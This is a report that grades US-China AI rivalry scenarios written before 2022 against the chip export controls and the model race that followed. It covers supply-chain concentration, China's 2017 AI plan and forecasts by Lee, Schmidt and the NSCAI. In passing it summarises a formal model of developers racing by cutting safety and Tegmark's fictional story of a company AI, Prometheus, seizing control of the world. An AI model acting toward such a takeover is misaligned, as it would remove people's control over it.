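# US–China rivalry in AI scenarios written before 2022, scored against chip controls and the race that followed

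## Background: the rivalry, the scenarios and the chip supply chain

Artificial intelligence is one of the main fields in which the United States and China compete. Companies in the two countries build most of the world's leading AI models, and since about 2017 both governments have treated the technology as a matter of national power. Between about 2014 and 2021, many book authors, government commissions, forecasters and war-game designers tried to predict how the contest would go, and enough time has now passed to check their predictions. Many of them expected China to take the lead before long.

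### Scenarios, forecasts and the January 2022 line

The word "scenario" came into planning from the film business. Hollywood had already replaced it with "screenplay" when the humorist Leo Rosten suggested it for the hypothetical stories of Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. According to Spaniol and Rowland's *Defining scenario* (2019), Kahn reportedly liked the word because it emphasized making up a story more than forecasting. Spaniol and Rowland reviewed more than 400 full and partial definitions and found that the field agrees fairly well on what a scenario is, although scholars have complained since Kahn's time that it doesn't. A scenario is set in the future and refers to outside forces at work there. It is a possible and plausible story or narrative description, and it belongs to a systematically prepared set of alternatives.

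A forecast, in the strict sense, carries a probability. Tetlock and Scoblic (2021), in *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, distinguish scenario planners, who think there are too many possible futures to judge them as more than plausible or implausible, from forecasters, who think they can calculate the odds. This difference affects scoring. If a forecaster gives 70 percent odds to each of a hundred events, about seventy of them should happen. A scenario has no such number, and its author can always reply, with some justification, that it was never a prediction. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan even if they think one unlikely, and nobody considers the plan a failure if the crisis doesn't happen.

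But a scenario also rests on beliefs about how the world works, such as the belief that the country with the most data will build the best AI. Those beliefs can be false whether or not the plot comes true, and they are the part worth testing. This report therefore uses "older scenario" to mean any account of AI's future, narrative or forecast, published before January 2022.

The pre-2022 cutoff makes sense because of two events in autumn 2022. On 7 October the US Commerce Department announced rules to restrict China's ability to buy and make certain high-end chips (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022). An export control is a government rule that requires a licence, often refused, to send listed goods, software or services to certain buyers. On 30 November the American company OpenAI released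 ChatGPT, which soon set growth records for a technology product (HISTORY.com editors, *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*, 2025). Anyone writing about the rivalry after that autumn knew that Washington had made chips its main tool and that the public would meet AI as a chatbot, while someone writing in 2021 had to guess.

A careful writer in 2021 already had clues to both the chip controls and the race that followed. OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in 2020. The earliest US controls, on particular Chinese companies and on chipmaking equipment, came before October 2022, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. Missing these developments is therefore less forgivable in a text from 2021 than in one from 2016.

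### From a board game to a state plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's British subsidiary DeepMind to play the board game Go, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. More than 280 million people in China watched. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, a 19-year-old from China who was then the world's best player. Kai-Fu Lee, in *AI Superpowers* (2018), called these victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of October 1957 that alarmed Americans and led to the founding of NASA. Kai-Fu Lee ran a venture-capital fund in Beijing, so he could see the excitement up close but also had a reason to promote it.

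Less than two months after Ke Jie's defeat, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. According to the document, it was completed on 8 July 2017 and released on 20 July. The timing alone does not show whether the match caused the plan. The targets below use the English wording of DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017), a translation by four China specialists. The money figures are minimum industry sizes in Chinese yuan (RMB).

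| By | Where Chinese AI should stand | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Overall technology and use "in step with globally advanced levels" | 150 billion | 1 trillion |
| 2025 | Breakthroughs in basic theory; "some technologies and applications achieve a world-leading level" | 400 billion | 5 trillion |
| 2030 | Theory, technology and use at "world-leading levels, making China the world's primary AI innovation center" | 1 trillion | 10 trillion |

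The industry figures can be checked once someone decides what counts as a "related" industry. The levels are much harder to check, because a country could be the world's primary innovation centre by number of papers or factories and still not have the best model. As of December 2026, only the 2020 and 2025 targets have fallen due, and the 2030 target is still ahead.

The State Council acknowledged that China lacked "high-end chips" and original results in basic theory and core algorithms, and that its top AI talent fell far short of demand. It listed "massive data resources" and a huge home market as strengths. This assessment was available in English from 1 August 2017.

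The plan caused alarm in Washington. Hass and Balin, writing for the Brookings Institution during Donald Trump's first term, described near-daily references to the Cold War and frequent talk of an AI "arms race", and quoted the head of a technology trade group on a newfound "hysteria" about losing the lead. The government tightened its screening of foreign investment, imposed tariffs and brought more prosecutions for economic espionage. But Hass and Balin thought the arms-race language hid more than it explained, and that China's bid to overtake the United States was "more ambition than achievement to date".

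### How a model comes to depend on chips

A current AI model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, and instructions for multiplying and adding them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. To train the model, the developer's computers process enormous amounts of text or images and adjust the weights a little at a time until the outputs improve. Running the trained model on new requests is called inference. Training and inference both require a vast amount of arithmetic. The processing power they use is called compute, and specialised chips supply most of it.

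These chips are also called accelerators. CSET's *AI Chips* (from a research centre at Georgetown University) explains that they perform many calculations at once, whereas the main processor in an ordinary computer performs them one after another. They also use less precise numbers, so each calculation needs fewer transistors. Nvidia's accelerators are graphics processors, or GPUs, which suit any highly parallel arithmetic, while Google's tensor processing units, or TPUs, are more specialised. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by Grunewald and Phenicie, reports estimates of 10,000 Nvidia chips for training GPT-3 and 25,000 newer ones for GPT-4 in 2023, and plans that followed for a supercomputer with 400,000 chips of a later generation. An Nvidia H100 cost about $34,000 when it came out in 2022. At the leading AI companies for which Epoch AI could find a breakdown, chips and time on them make up 54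 to 62 percent of total spending.

To design an accelerator, engineers spend a year or longer using specialised software to turn a list of requirements into a blueprint. Most design companies then send the files to another company's factory. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD use the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Machines there coat a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon, with a light-sensitive chemical. They shine ultraviolet light through a mask that carries the circuit pattern, then etch away the material that the pattern leaves bare. They repeat this layer by layer, in a process of hundreds of steps. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the lithography machines that use it.

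A fast processor also needs memory that can keep up. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips connected vertically through the silicon. In a step called advanced packaging, TSMC places several of these stacks beside the processor on a thin layer of silicon wiring to make the finished chip. By the end of 2025, HBM accounted for about two-thirds of the four big US chip designers' spending on components, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024, but memory replaced it in 2025, and Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027.

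Most of the shares in the next table come from Akimitsu (2026), a study in *Artificial Intelligence* of how few suppliers there are at each step of the chip supply chain. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) names the Japanese firms.

| Link | Main suppliers | Country | Share of the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Three firms | Mainly United States | 74% for the three |
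| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD; Huawei | United States; China | Nvidia: over 66% of AI computing capacity |
| Wafers and light-sensitive chemicals | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO, JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo | Japan | 90% of wafers for the top five firms worldwide |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | 100% |
| Fabrication of the most advanced chips | TSMC | Taiwan | 92% for Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung; Micron | South Korea; United States | Practically 100% for the three |
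| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | 90% |
| Gallium, a metal used in chips | Chinese refiners | China | 99% |

Some of these numbers depend on which chips are counted. Akimitsu gives one firm 86 percent of the accelerator market, well above Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia. The gap is probably due to Google's TPUs, which many market estimates leave out because Google rents them out instead of selling them. The sources agree more closely on fabrication, where Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of advanced production at about 90 percent.

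Akimitsu also compares all the links on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a measure of market concentration that antitrust agencies use. The index is the sum of the squares of suppliers' market shares, multiplied by 10,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and TSMC's 90 percent share of packaging alone contributes 0.9² × 10,000, or 8,100. US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The use of AI models scores about 1,150, so competition among the well-known AI companies is fairly open, but the supply chain they depend on has very few suppliers.

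An owner in such a position gets most of its leverage from withholding supply. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a one percent rise in its price raises the product's cost by θ percent. Gallium is a tiny part of the cost of a chip, so even a steep rise in its price would hardly raise the chip's cost, but a chipmaker that needs gallium and can get none has to stop production. This is why governments use export licences here rather than taxes.

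No country holds the whole chip supply chain. American companies dominate design but depend on factories in Taiwan, which in turn depend on Dutch machines and Japanese materials. To keep the best chips from China, the US government therefore needs firms in several other countries to comply. China has chip designers and controls much of the supply of some raw materials, but it is weak in fabrication, lithography and memory. After US controls cut Huawei off from much of what TSMC could offer, Huawei had its Ascend chips made through a separate supply chain, and they made up roughly 6 percent of the world's AI chips in 2025.

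### The developers and their weights

The main American developers in December 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, followed by Elon Musk's xAI. Sarma and colleagues note that all four released major models within 25 days in late 2025, and that each briefly topped the benchmarks before the next one arrived. The best-known Chinese developers are Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and Z.ai. The Chinese field is still growing. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* describes three big companies from other parts of the technology industry that are starting to build their own large models.

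In this report, the frontier means the most capable AI models publicly released at a given date. Other writers use the word far more loosely. Akimitsu counts 164 "frontier" models for 2025, 79 from Chinese organisations and 68 from American ones, but this count does not show which country was ahead. The capability gap measures only how far the best Chinese model is behind the best US model, in score or in months.

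The two sides also tend to release their models differently. The leading American models are closed, so customers send requests to the company's servers and never hold the model itself. Many Chinese models are open-weight, which means the developer publishes the weights and anyone with enough hardware can download them, run the model on their own machines and train it further for a particular task. Once the weights are out, neither the developer nor a government can withdraw them. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), from the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily Online, uses "open source" for this, though in ordinary software, where the term comes from, it means publishing the code.

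Open-weight models now rank close to the best closed models. In July 2026 Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, sixteen times as many as GPT-3. The independent evaluator Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world, behind closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Xinhua, a state news agency, presents openness as a Chinese gift to poorer countries. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) suggest in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that the motive is more practical, because models that a company can run and change itself are worth more when foreign suppliers may cut it off. That can't be the only motive, since the State Council had already made open-source sharing one of the four basic principles of its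 2017 plan.

### Six assumptions

Six assumptions recur in the older scenarios, and the years since 2022 allow a test of each.

- Lead claim: China would match and then pass the United States in AI by a stated time.
- Resource claim: one particular input (data, talent or chips) would decide the contest.
- Shock claim: one dramatic event, a "Sputnik moment", would make a state mobilise.
- Arms-race claim: the two governments would drive AI development against each other, as in a weapons race.
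- Two-bloc claim: other countries would matter little or have to line up behind one of the two powers.
- Decisive-lead claim: whoever is first to very advanced AI gains a lasting advantage over all others.

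## What the older scenarios assumed about the United States and China

Scoring the six assumptions requires a record of who made each one, when, and in what words. The exact words matter because Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, became known for a prediction about China that came from the Chinese government.

### Choosing the texts

The texts below date from 2013 to 2021 and include a mathematical model, popular books, policy essays, a government commission's report, a novel and a role-playing game. Most are well known and all are in English, which biases the sample. Well-known texts tend to make bolder claims, because a forecast that the United States would stay a little ahead for a long time doesn't sell many books. Chinese authors are also nearly absent. The State Council's 2017 plan records what Beijing wanted, but it is poor evidence of what Chinese strategists expected to happen.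 Low scores would show that the texts English-speaking officials and readers were most likely to come across did poorly, but not that everyone in 2018 was wrong.

### Races without countries

The earliest text, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), has no countries in it. It models several teams racing to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, so at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

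In the first case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If all *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also makes its own AI riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the expected gain equals this loss, which gives *s* = μ/(*en*), up to the maximum of 1.

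With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, each team chooses a safety level of *s* = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it is 80 percent. If enmity between the two teams falls by half, they take full precautions and the risk disappears. If two teams with full enmity learn their own capabilities, or each other's, the chance of disaster rises to two in three. When everyone's capability is public, a leader with a close rival has a strong reason to take fewer precautions.

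Armstrong and his co-authors put the arms race and the winner's prize into the model as premises, so the calculation is no evidence for either. They never mentioned the United States or China. Anyone who writes those names on the two teams has to show separately that governments, rather than companies, decide how much safety to give up. (Bostrom turned to the history of real technology races in *Superintelligence*, in 2014.)

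Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) opens with a story in which a secretive team inside a company builds an AI called Prometheus, earns money with it online, builds a media empire and ends up in control of the world. Tegmark claimed about as strongly as anyone that a lead in AI could be decisive, but in his story a few employees hold that lead. China hardly figures, and no superpower influences the outcome.

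### Two popular books on China's data

Kai-Fu Lee's *AI Superpowers* (2018) did more than any other book to spread the idea that data would give China the lead in AI. Lee argued that the big discovery, deep learning, had already happened and its algorithms were widely known. The "age of discovery" had therefore given way to an "age of implementation", in which competent engineers could do what had recently taken geniuses. In IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, an interview about the book, he named speed, execution, capital and data as what now mattered, and gave China the edge in all four.

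The interviewer asked whether Chinese companies really had more data than Google. Lee conceded that Google probably had more users, but he thought data from one population with the same language and habits could be more useful than data from many countries, since what Google learns in Estonia may not help it in India. He also considered how much a company knows about each person. The average Chinese internet user spent half their time online in WeChat, an app that combined messaging with payments, taxis, shopping and much else.

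This is a reasonable argument about AI that recommends products or approves loans, but it depends on the discoveries being over, and Lee offered little to readers who doubted that. Chips were also missing from the book's four "building blocks" of an AI superpower, which SuperSummary, a publisher of study guides, quotes as abundant data, tenacious entrepreneurs, well-trained AI scientists and a supportive policy environment.

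Sources differ on when, and how confidently, Lee predicted that China would overtake the United States in AI. In the book, he wrote that applying AI skilfully was China's best opportunity to catch up with the United States and "possibly surpass" it. Chandler (2018), reviewing the book for Fortune in *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World*, summarized its outlook as China overtaking within a decade. NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the 'AI superpowers' war against the US*, published after a talk Lee gave in New York, put this as little as two years away, at least in business AI. Lee may well have said different things to different audiences, and the book also gives numerical estimates for separate kinds of AI. But "possibly" and "in two years" are different forecasts and need separate grades.

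In passages that Chandler quotes, Lee predicted that the gap between China and the United States "will pale" beside the gap between those two and everyone else, who will be "left to pick up the scraps". He expected American companies to take the developed markets and Chinese companies to have the better chance in Southeast Asia, Africa and the Middle East. In 2020 he told Project Syndicate, a publisher of opinion pieces, that there was a clear "US-China AI duopoly".

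Kai-Fu Lee was much less interested in an arms race. Fortune's *Ex-Google Exec Kai-Fu Lee Says China Is Winning the Race* (2018) quotes him on a "global race", but he meant a race, mostly between companies, to implement AI faster and better. In his book, he told readers not to waste time worrying about who would win. He thought the real crisis was that about half the world's jobs were in danger.

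Amy Webb, founder of the Future Today Institute, a forecasting firm, applied the data argument to war in *The Big Nine* (2019). The nine are six American companies and three Chinese ones: Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. In *China and the AI Edge*, an excerpt from the book, Webb wrote that no other country had as much data as China. She expected future wars to be "fought by code" and thought China was already "dangerously far ahead of the West" in that respect. She cited Chinese surveillance drones built to look like birds, Chinese investment in American firms, and the revolt at Google over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against the contract. These examples are about effort and political will. Webb didn't compare what the two militaries' AI systems could do, so the passage doesn't support a claim as strong as "far ahead".

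The book then describes three futures, which run to 2069 according to Science News' *Nine companies are steering the future of artificial intelligence*. ProSPER, a group at Washington University in St. Louis that read the book for a 2022 book club, summarised them.

- Optimistic: Washington writes a national AI strategy and the American companies cooperate. A democratic alliance forms, and China's economy falters until Beijing gives up its authoritarian agenda in order to join.
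- Pragmatic: The American companies put speed before safety and fight over government money. China colonises parts of Africa and Asia, hacks Western devices and conquers the United States digitally.
- Catastrophic: The US government never forms a lasting partnership with its technology companies. China becomes the leading AI power, shuts the West out of its systems, and finally exterminates the population of the United States and its allies through flaws in medical nanorobots.

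The ProSPER readers complained that all three of Webb's scenarios amount to a cold war, and that her real aim was to argue that the United States should curb China. The complaint has some merit. In the scenarios, China either gives in or wins outright, depending mostly on American choices. None of them has China spending years close behind the United States without passing it.

### How Beijing's timetable became Schmidt's forecast

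On 1 November 2017 Eric Schmidt spoke at a conference of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He was executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and also chaired a Pentagon advisory board. According to the transcript, *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), his host asked how the United States stood relative to China, and Schmidt cited China's new AI strategy, which he called pretty simple. He said that under it China would catch up by 2020, be better than the United States by 2025, and dominate the AI industries by 2030. He emphasized that the Chinese government itself had said this.

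The timetable came from Beijing, but Schmidt's paraphrase of it was stronger than the original. The State Council's goal for 2025 was to reach a world-leading level in "some technologies and applications", which a country can do and still be behind overall.

Schmidt gave his own forecast later, when an audience member asked how likely the United States was to remain dominant in five years. He assumed that the American lead would continue over that period and that China would "catch up extremely quickly". By the end of it, around November 2022, the two might "possibly" be at about the same level. He was impressed by how fast China was improving, but he found it hard to see how it could have passed the United States by then.

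Before the session ended, a questioner from the State Department mixed up Schmidt's statement with Beijing's, telling Schmidt he had said China would be ahead by 2020. Neither Schmidt nor Beijing had said that. Schmidt didn't correct him, and then disputed that Chinese progress had to mean an arms race.

The press coverage made it worse. Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* quotes both statements correctly and attributes the timetable to the Chinese plan, but its headline attributes it to Schmidt. Breaking Defense's *Our Artificial Intelligence 'Sputnik Moment' Is Now* (2017) reports the five-year lead correctly but says Schmidt expected China to "pass us" extremely quickly, where the CNAS transcript has "catch up". CNAS edited the transcript for clarity, so it could in principle be wrong, but Defense One's reporter also heard "catch up". A month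 later, the CNAS commentary *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017) left out the word "some" and described Beijing as having announced that it would lead the world in AI technology by 2025.

The Chinese government set the targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030, so they need to be scored separately from Schmidt's forecast, which runs to late 2022 and ends with the two countries tied.

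In the same talk, Schmidt named talent and data when asked what gives a company its advantage. He compared 2017 to the period after Sputnik and said "this is that moment". Bob Work, a former deputy defence secretary who was in the audience, agreed that a national effort was needed but told Breaking Defense that a country that waits for its Sputnik moment will be too far behind. When the host asked whether the United States should keep parts of the technology from other countries, Schmidt doubted it would work. He said the mathematics was too widely understood and "there isn't a fissile material that you can sort of constrain".

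### Two warnings and an "if"

In August 2020 Schmidt and Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, made the stronger claim that China would overtake the United States in AI on the current trajectory. Their Belfer Center paper, *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, predicted that the United States would keep a narrow lead for five years, after which China would catch up and quickly pass it. In 2017 Schmidt had expected rough parity by about 2022, so the 2020 forecast moved that date to about 2025. Each forecast has to be scored against its own date, because a forecast whose date keeps moving can never be tested.

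The essay gives far more evidence than Webb's excerpt. Allison and Schmidt compared the two countries on products, investment, research papers and patents, competitions, talent, and the conditions that governments and public attitudes create. WeChat Pay had 900 million Chinese users, against 22 million for Apple Pay in the United States. Chinese teams took the top five places in a 2018 face-recognition contest, and China filed 2.5 times as many AI patents as the United States that year. The Allen Institute for AI forecast that China would pass the United States in the most-cited 1 percent of AI papers by 2025. Most of these numbers measure AI adoption or output. Allison and Schmidt admitted that patents vary in quality and that China was still behind in breakthrough papers.

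They stated the resource claim explicitly: "In AI, brain power matters more than computing power." They called China the Saudi Arabia of data. They also expected the United States to keep its lead in advanced semiconductors for another decade, but didn't treat that lead as potentially decisive. To their credit, they spelled out a condition that Lee had not emphasized. China had the advantage if the next decade was about implementation, and the United States had it if progress came from breakthroughs on the scale of deep learning.

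Allison and Schmidt called the contest a race that the United States "can and must win", but it also worried them. The nuclear arms race eventually became somewhat stable because neither side could attack without being destroyed, and Allison and Schmidt could find no similar point of stability for AI. They asked whether Washington and Beijing should explore joint limits, as Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, had considered sharing control of the atom with Moscow in 1945. They also quoted the then defence secretary, Mark Esper, who thought that the first nation to harness AI would have a decisive battlefield advantage for many years.

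The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a 15-member body set up by Congress, published its conclusions in March 2021, with Schmidt as chair and Work as vice chair. NSCAI's *Final Report* warned that China had the might, talent and ambition to surpass the United States as the world's AI leader in the next decade "if current trends do not change". Most of the report recommended ways for Washington to change those trends, such as doubling non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. If China isn't ahead in 2031, the commissioners could therefore attribute that to the United States taking their advice, rather than to a mistake in their forecast.

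Some of these claims described 2021, so they are easier to check than predictions. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work called China an AI peer in many areas and a leader in some applications.

The commission's view of which resources mattered had changed a lot since Schmidt's talk. Schmidt and Work still called talent the "holy grail", but they put computing power beside data, and warned that a single plant, separated from China by 110 miles of water, made the vast majority of the most advanced chips. Chips were somewhat like fissile material, in that governments could try to restrict access to them. The commission wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips and to coordinate export controls on chipmaking equipment with its allies.

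The commissioners also thought that AI gave "significant first-mover advantages", which is a weaker claim than that it gave a lasting lead over everyone. They said the contest was not like the space race, but they still wanted the United States to win it with a coalition of democracies, while talking to China and Russia about keeping AI from setting off a crisis.

These texts are less independent than they look. Schmidt is behind the talk, the essay and the commission. Allison toured Beijing's technology district with Lee as his guide, and the essay draws on Lee's book. Their shared claim that China is a peer or soon will be is therefore closer to two opinions than to four. Several of the texts also came from people with something to gain. The commission included senior executives of Amazon, Oracle, Microsoft and Google, companies that could expect business from a national AI effort. The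 warnings may still be true, but these ties are a reason to judge them by their evidence rather than by how many people endorsed them.

### A novel and a game

Elliot Ackerman, a novelist and former marine, and James Stavridis, a retired admiral, published *2034: A Novel of the Next World War* in March 2021. In the novel, China uses superior cyber technology to cut off the communications of American warships in the South China Sea. The war escalates until each side has destroyed some of the other's cities with nuclear weapons, and India steps in to end it. AI has a small part, but the novel is useful here because it breaks with the usual pattern in two ways. China's technical lead doesn't win the war, and the country that comes out strongest belongs to neither camp.

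In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2020), Shahar Avin, Ross Gruetzemacher and James Fox described a game they had spent two years developing and had run more than 30 times, with groups of 3 to 70. Players take the parts of people such as political leaders and heads of technology companies. The designers choose the roles and what the technology can do, and the players decide whether to race, cooperate or cheat. A game like this produces no forecast to grade. It can show that a race starts easily among people who have read the same books, but that is weaker evidence about real governments. Other authors gave dates, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2021 published a year-by-year story that ran to 2026.

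### The early dissenters

In March 2018, six months before Lee's book came out, Jeffrey Ding of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published *Deciphering China's AI Dream*. The paper compared the two countries on four drivers of AI: hardware, data, research and the commercial ecosystem. China was behind on every driver except data, and scored 17 to the United States' 33 on an index that combined all four. The index scores depend on how Ding weighted the drivers, but the ranking on each driver does not. Those rankings were already public when later writers described China as a full peer.

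In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of an AI arms race was itself a risk, because it could push developers to neglect safety and help bring about the race it described.

The dissent that mattered most for later policy was about resources and came from CSET, the Georgetown research centre. Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, argued that leading AI needed specialised chips and that China couldn't make them without foreign machines. Chipmakers name each generation by a length in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean newer technology. China's best factory had reached 14 nanometres, against 5 for the world's leaders. Only ASML made EUV lithography machines, and only ASML and Nikon, a Japanese firm, made the next best kind. Khan estimated that if the Netherlands, Japan and the United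 States all refused to sell, Chinese factories would eventually fall back to 90 nanometres at best, while leading AI chips needed 16 or smaller. He thought China would very likely fail to build a competitive lithography industry within a decade. He also listed the drawbacks of such controls, including lost sales for the toolmakers and Chinese retaliation.

Two months later, in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, Flynn (2020) assessed what a government might try to control. Flynn considered software and algorithms a poor choice, because companies gave many of them away and they spread online. Lithography machines were a good choice. One firm built a few dozen of the most advanced ones a year, at $116 million each, and they were too large and rare to smuggle easily. American, Japanese and Dutch firms together had 94 percent of the market for chipmaking equipment.

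Flynn argued that if Washington cut off chips before chipmaking equipment, China would have a reason to build both itself. In his view, this had happened before, when US controls stopped Intel from supplying processors for a Chinese supercomputer. Chinese engineers used their own processors instead, and the machine was the fastest in the world for two years.

Khan and Flynn (2020) then made the strongest form of the claim in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*. They thought that if China lost access to the foreign machines, it would be "nearly impossible" for Chinese firms to build state-of-the-art factories, or keep them running, any time soon. Like the commission's warning, this prediction is conditional, since it assumes that all three countries deny access.

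The CSET paper was advocacy too, with the stated aim of keeping China dependent. But it made a claim about particular machines and companies that others could check at the time. Its plan also gave the Netherlands and Japan something close to a veto, which conflicts with the idea that only two countries matter. The plan's central idea may have reached the commission's report through Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, who sat on the commission.

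### The texts against the six assumptions

"Silent" in the table also covers texts that mention a subject without taking a clear position. Only Allison and Schmidt's essay contains all six assumptions. CSET's work is the only one that puts chips first.

| Text | Lead | Resource | Shock | Arms race | Two blocs | Decisive lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues (2013) | Silent | Silent | Silent | Asserted, for unnamed teams | Silent | Asserted, as a premise |
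| Tegmark, opening story (2017) | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Asserted, for a company |
| Schmidt's talk at CNAS (2017) | Parity by late 2022, no overtaking | Asserted: talent and data | Asserted | Doubted | Silent | Silent |
| Ding (2018) | Denied, as of 2018 | Denied: four drivers count | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) | Silent | Silent | Silent | Denied as inevitable | Silent | Silent |
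| Lee (2018) | Asserted, with "possibly" | Asserted: data | Asserted | Played down | Asserted | Silent |
| Webb (2019) | Asserted | Asserted: data | Silent | Asserted | Asserted | Asserted in two of three futures |
| CSET: Khan (2019), Flynn (2020) | Denied, in chipmaking | Asserted: chips and the tools to make them | Silent | Silent | Denied | Silent |
| Avin and co-authors (2020) | Silent | Silent | Silent | Left to the players | Left to the players | Silent |
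| Allison and Schmidt, Belfer Center (2020) | Asserted, on the current trajectory | Asserted: data and talent | Asserted | Asserted, with worry | Asserted | Asserted, in war |
| NSCAI (2021) | Asserted, if trends don't change | Denied: talent, data and chips all count | Silent | Asserted | Asserted: democracies line up | Asserted in a weaker form |
| Ackerman and Stavridis (2021) | Asserted, in cyber war | Silent | Silent | Silent | Denied | Denied |

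## Turning the assumptions into claims that can be graded

A sentence like "China will lead the world in AI" can be defended after almost any outcome, because its author can choose afterwards what "lead" means. Graders have nearly as much freedom in scoring it. *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* reviews a yearly survey of the AI industry whose writers mark their own earlier forecasts. They gave themselves 5 out of 10, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the critic of arms-race talk, noted that they could have got away with 7 on the same facts.

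The usual safeguard is to write the grading rules first. *Situational Awareness*, a two-year scorecard for Leopold Aschenbrenner's essays of the same name, lists what would reverse each of its grades. For example, the forecast that AI would outpace college graduates counts as wrong if, by the end of 2026, the best models still can't finish most entry-level office tasks without a human correcting their work.

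Grading rules for the older scenarios can't be blind in this way, because anyone writing them in December 2026 already knows about ChatGPT and the chip controls. A grader can still use the scenarios' own dates and measures, where the texts include them, and apply the same definitions to every author.

### Actor, measure, date and threshold

Each claim needs an actor, something to measure, a date and a threshold. The table gives default values for the six assumptions. If an author named a different date or measure, that replaces the default.

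| Claim | Actor | Measure | Date | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | Chinese and US developers | Capability gap between their best public models | The text's own | To match: no clear gap. To pass: ahead on several broad tests for months |
| Resource | Developers in both countries | Which shortage best explains the gap | December 2026 | The named input explains more than any other |
| Shock | A government | New money, laws or agencies that officials tie to the event | A year after the event | A change of course beyond existing plans |
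| Arms race | The two governments | Decisions on spending, safety and military use | December 2026 | Each repeatedly speeds up or drops precautions because of the other |
| Two blocs | Third countries | Who supplies their chips and models, and on what terms | December 2026 | Most deal with one side only and have little say over terms |
| Decisive lead | Whoever is first to very advanced AI | Time until rivals catch up, and power gained meanwhile | None given | Rivals can't catch up |

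A claim passes only if it holds across several tests and several months, because leading models often overtake one another. The arms-race row is about governments, so companies competing for customers don't count.

### Five grades

- Held: the event happened by the stated date and reached the threshold.
- Held in part: the event happened, but at a different time or on a different scale, or only some of its parts happened.
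- Failed: the date has passed and the event hasn't happened, or the opposite has.
- Unresolved: the date is still ahead, or the deciding evidence exists but isn't public yet.
- Not gradeable: no evidence could settle the claim, because the wording lacks a measure, because its condition never came true, or because equally reasonable measures lead to different grades.

A forecast gets "held in part" if the event it predicted happened, but later than predicted. A forecast that China would overtake the United States by 2025 has failed if China has only halved the gap, because saying that China would narrow the gap is a different and easier claim.

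### Conditions, alarms and decoration

Several of the warnings are conditional, including the AI commission's (if current trends don't change) and Khan and Flynn's (if all three toolmaking countries refuse to sell). A conditional warning is false only when the condition comes true and the predicted result doesn't, so a grader has to check the condition first. If the condition never came true, the warning can't be graded.

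Khan and Flynn's condition can be checked by looking up three governments' licensing decisions. "Current trends" is a much worse condition because some trend always changes. A grader can at best test the individual trend lines behind a warning like the commission's. For instance, the forecast Allison and Schmidt quoted about the most-cited AI papers has a measure and a date, and it doesn't depend on US chip policy.

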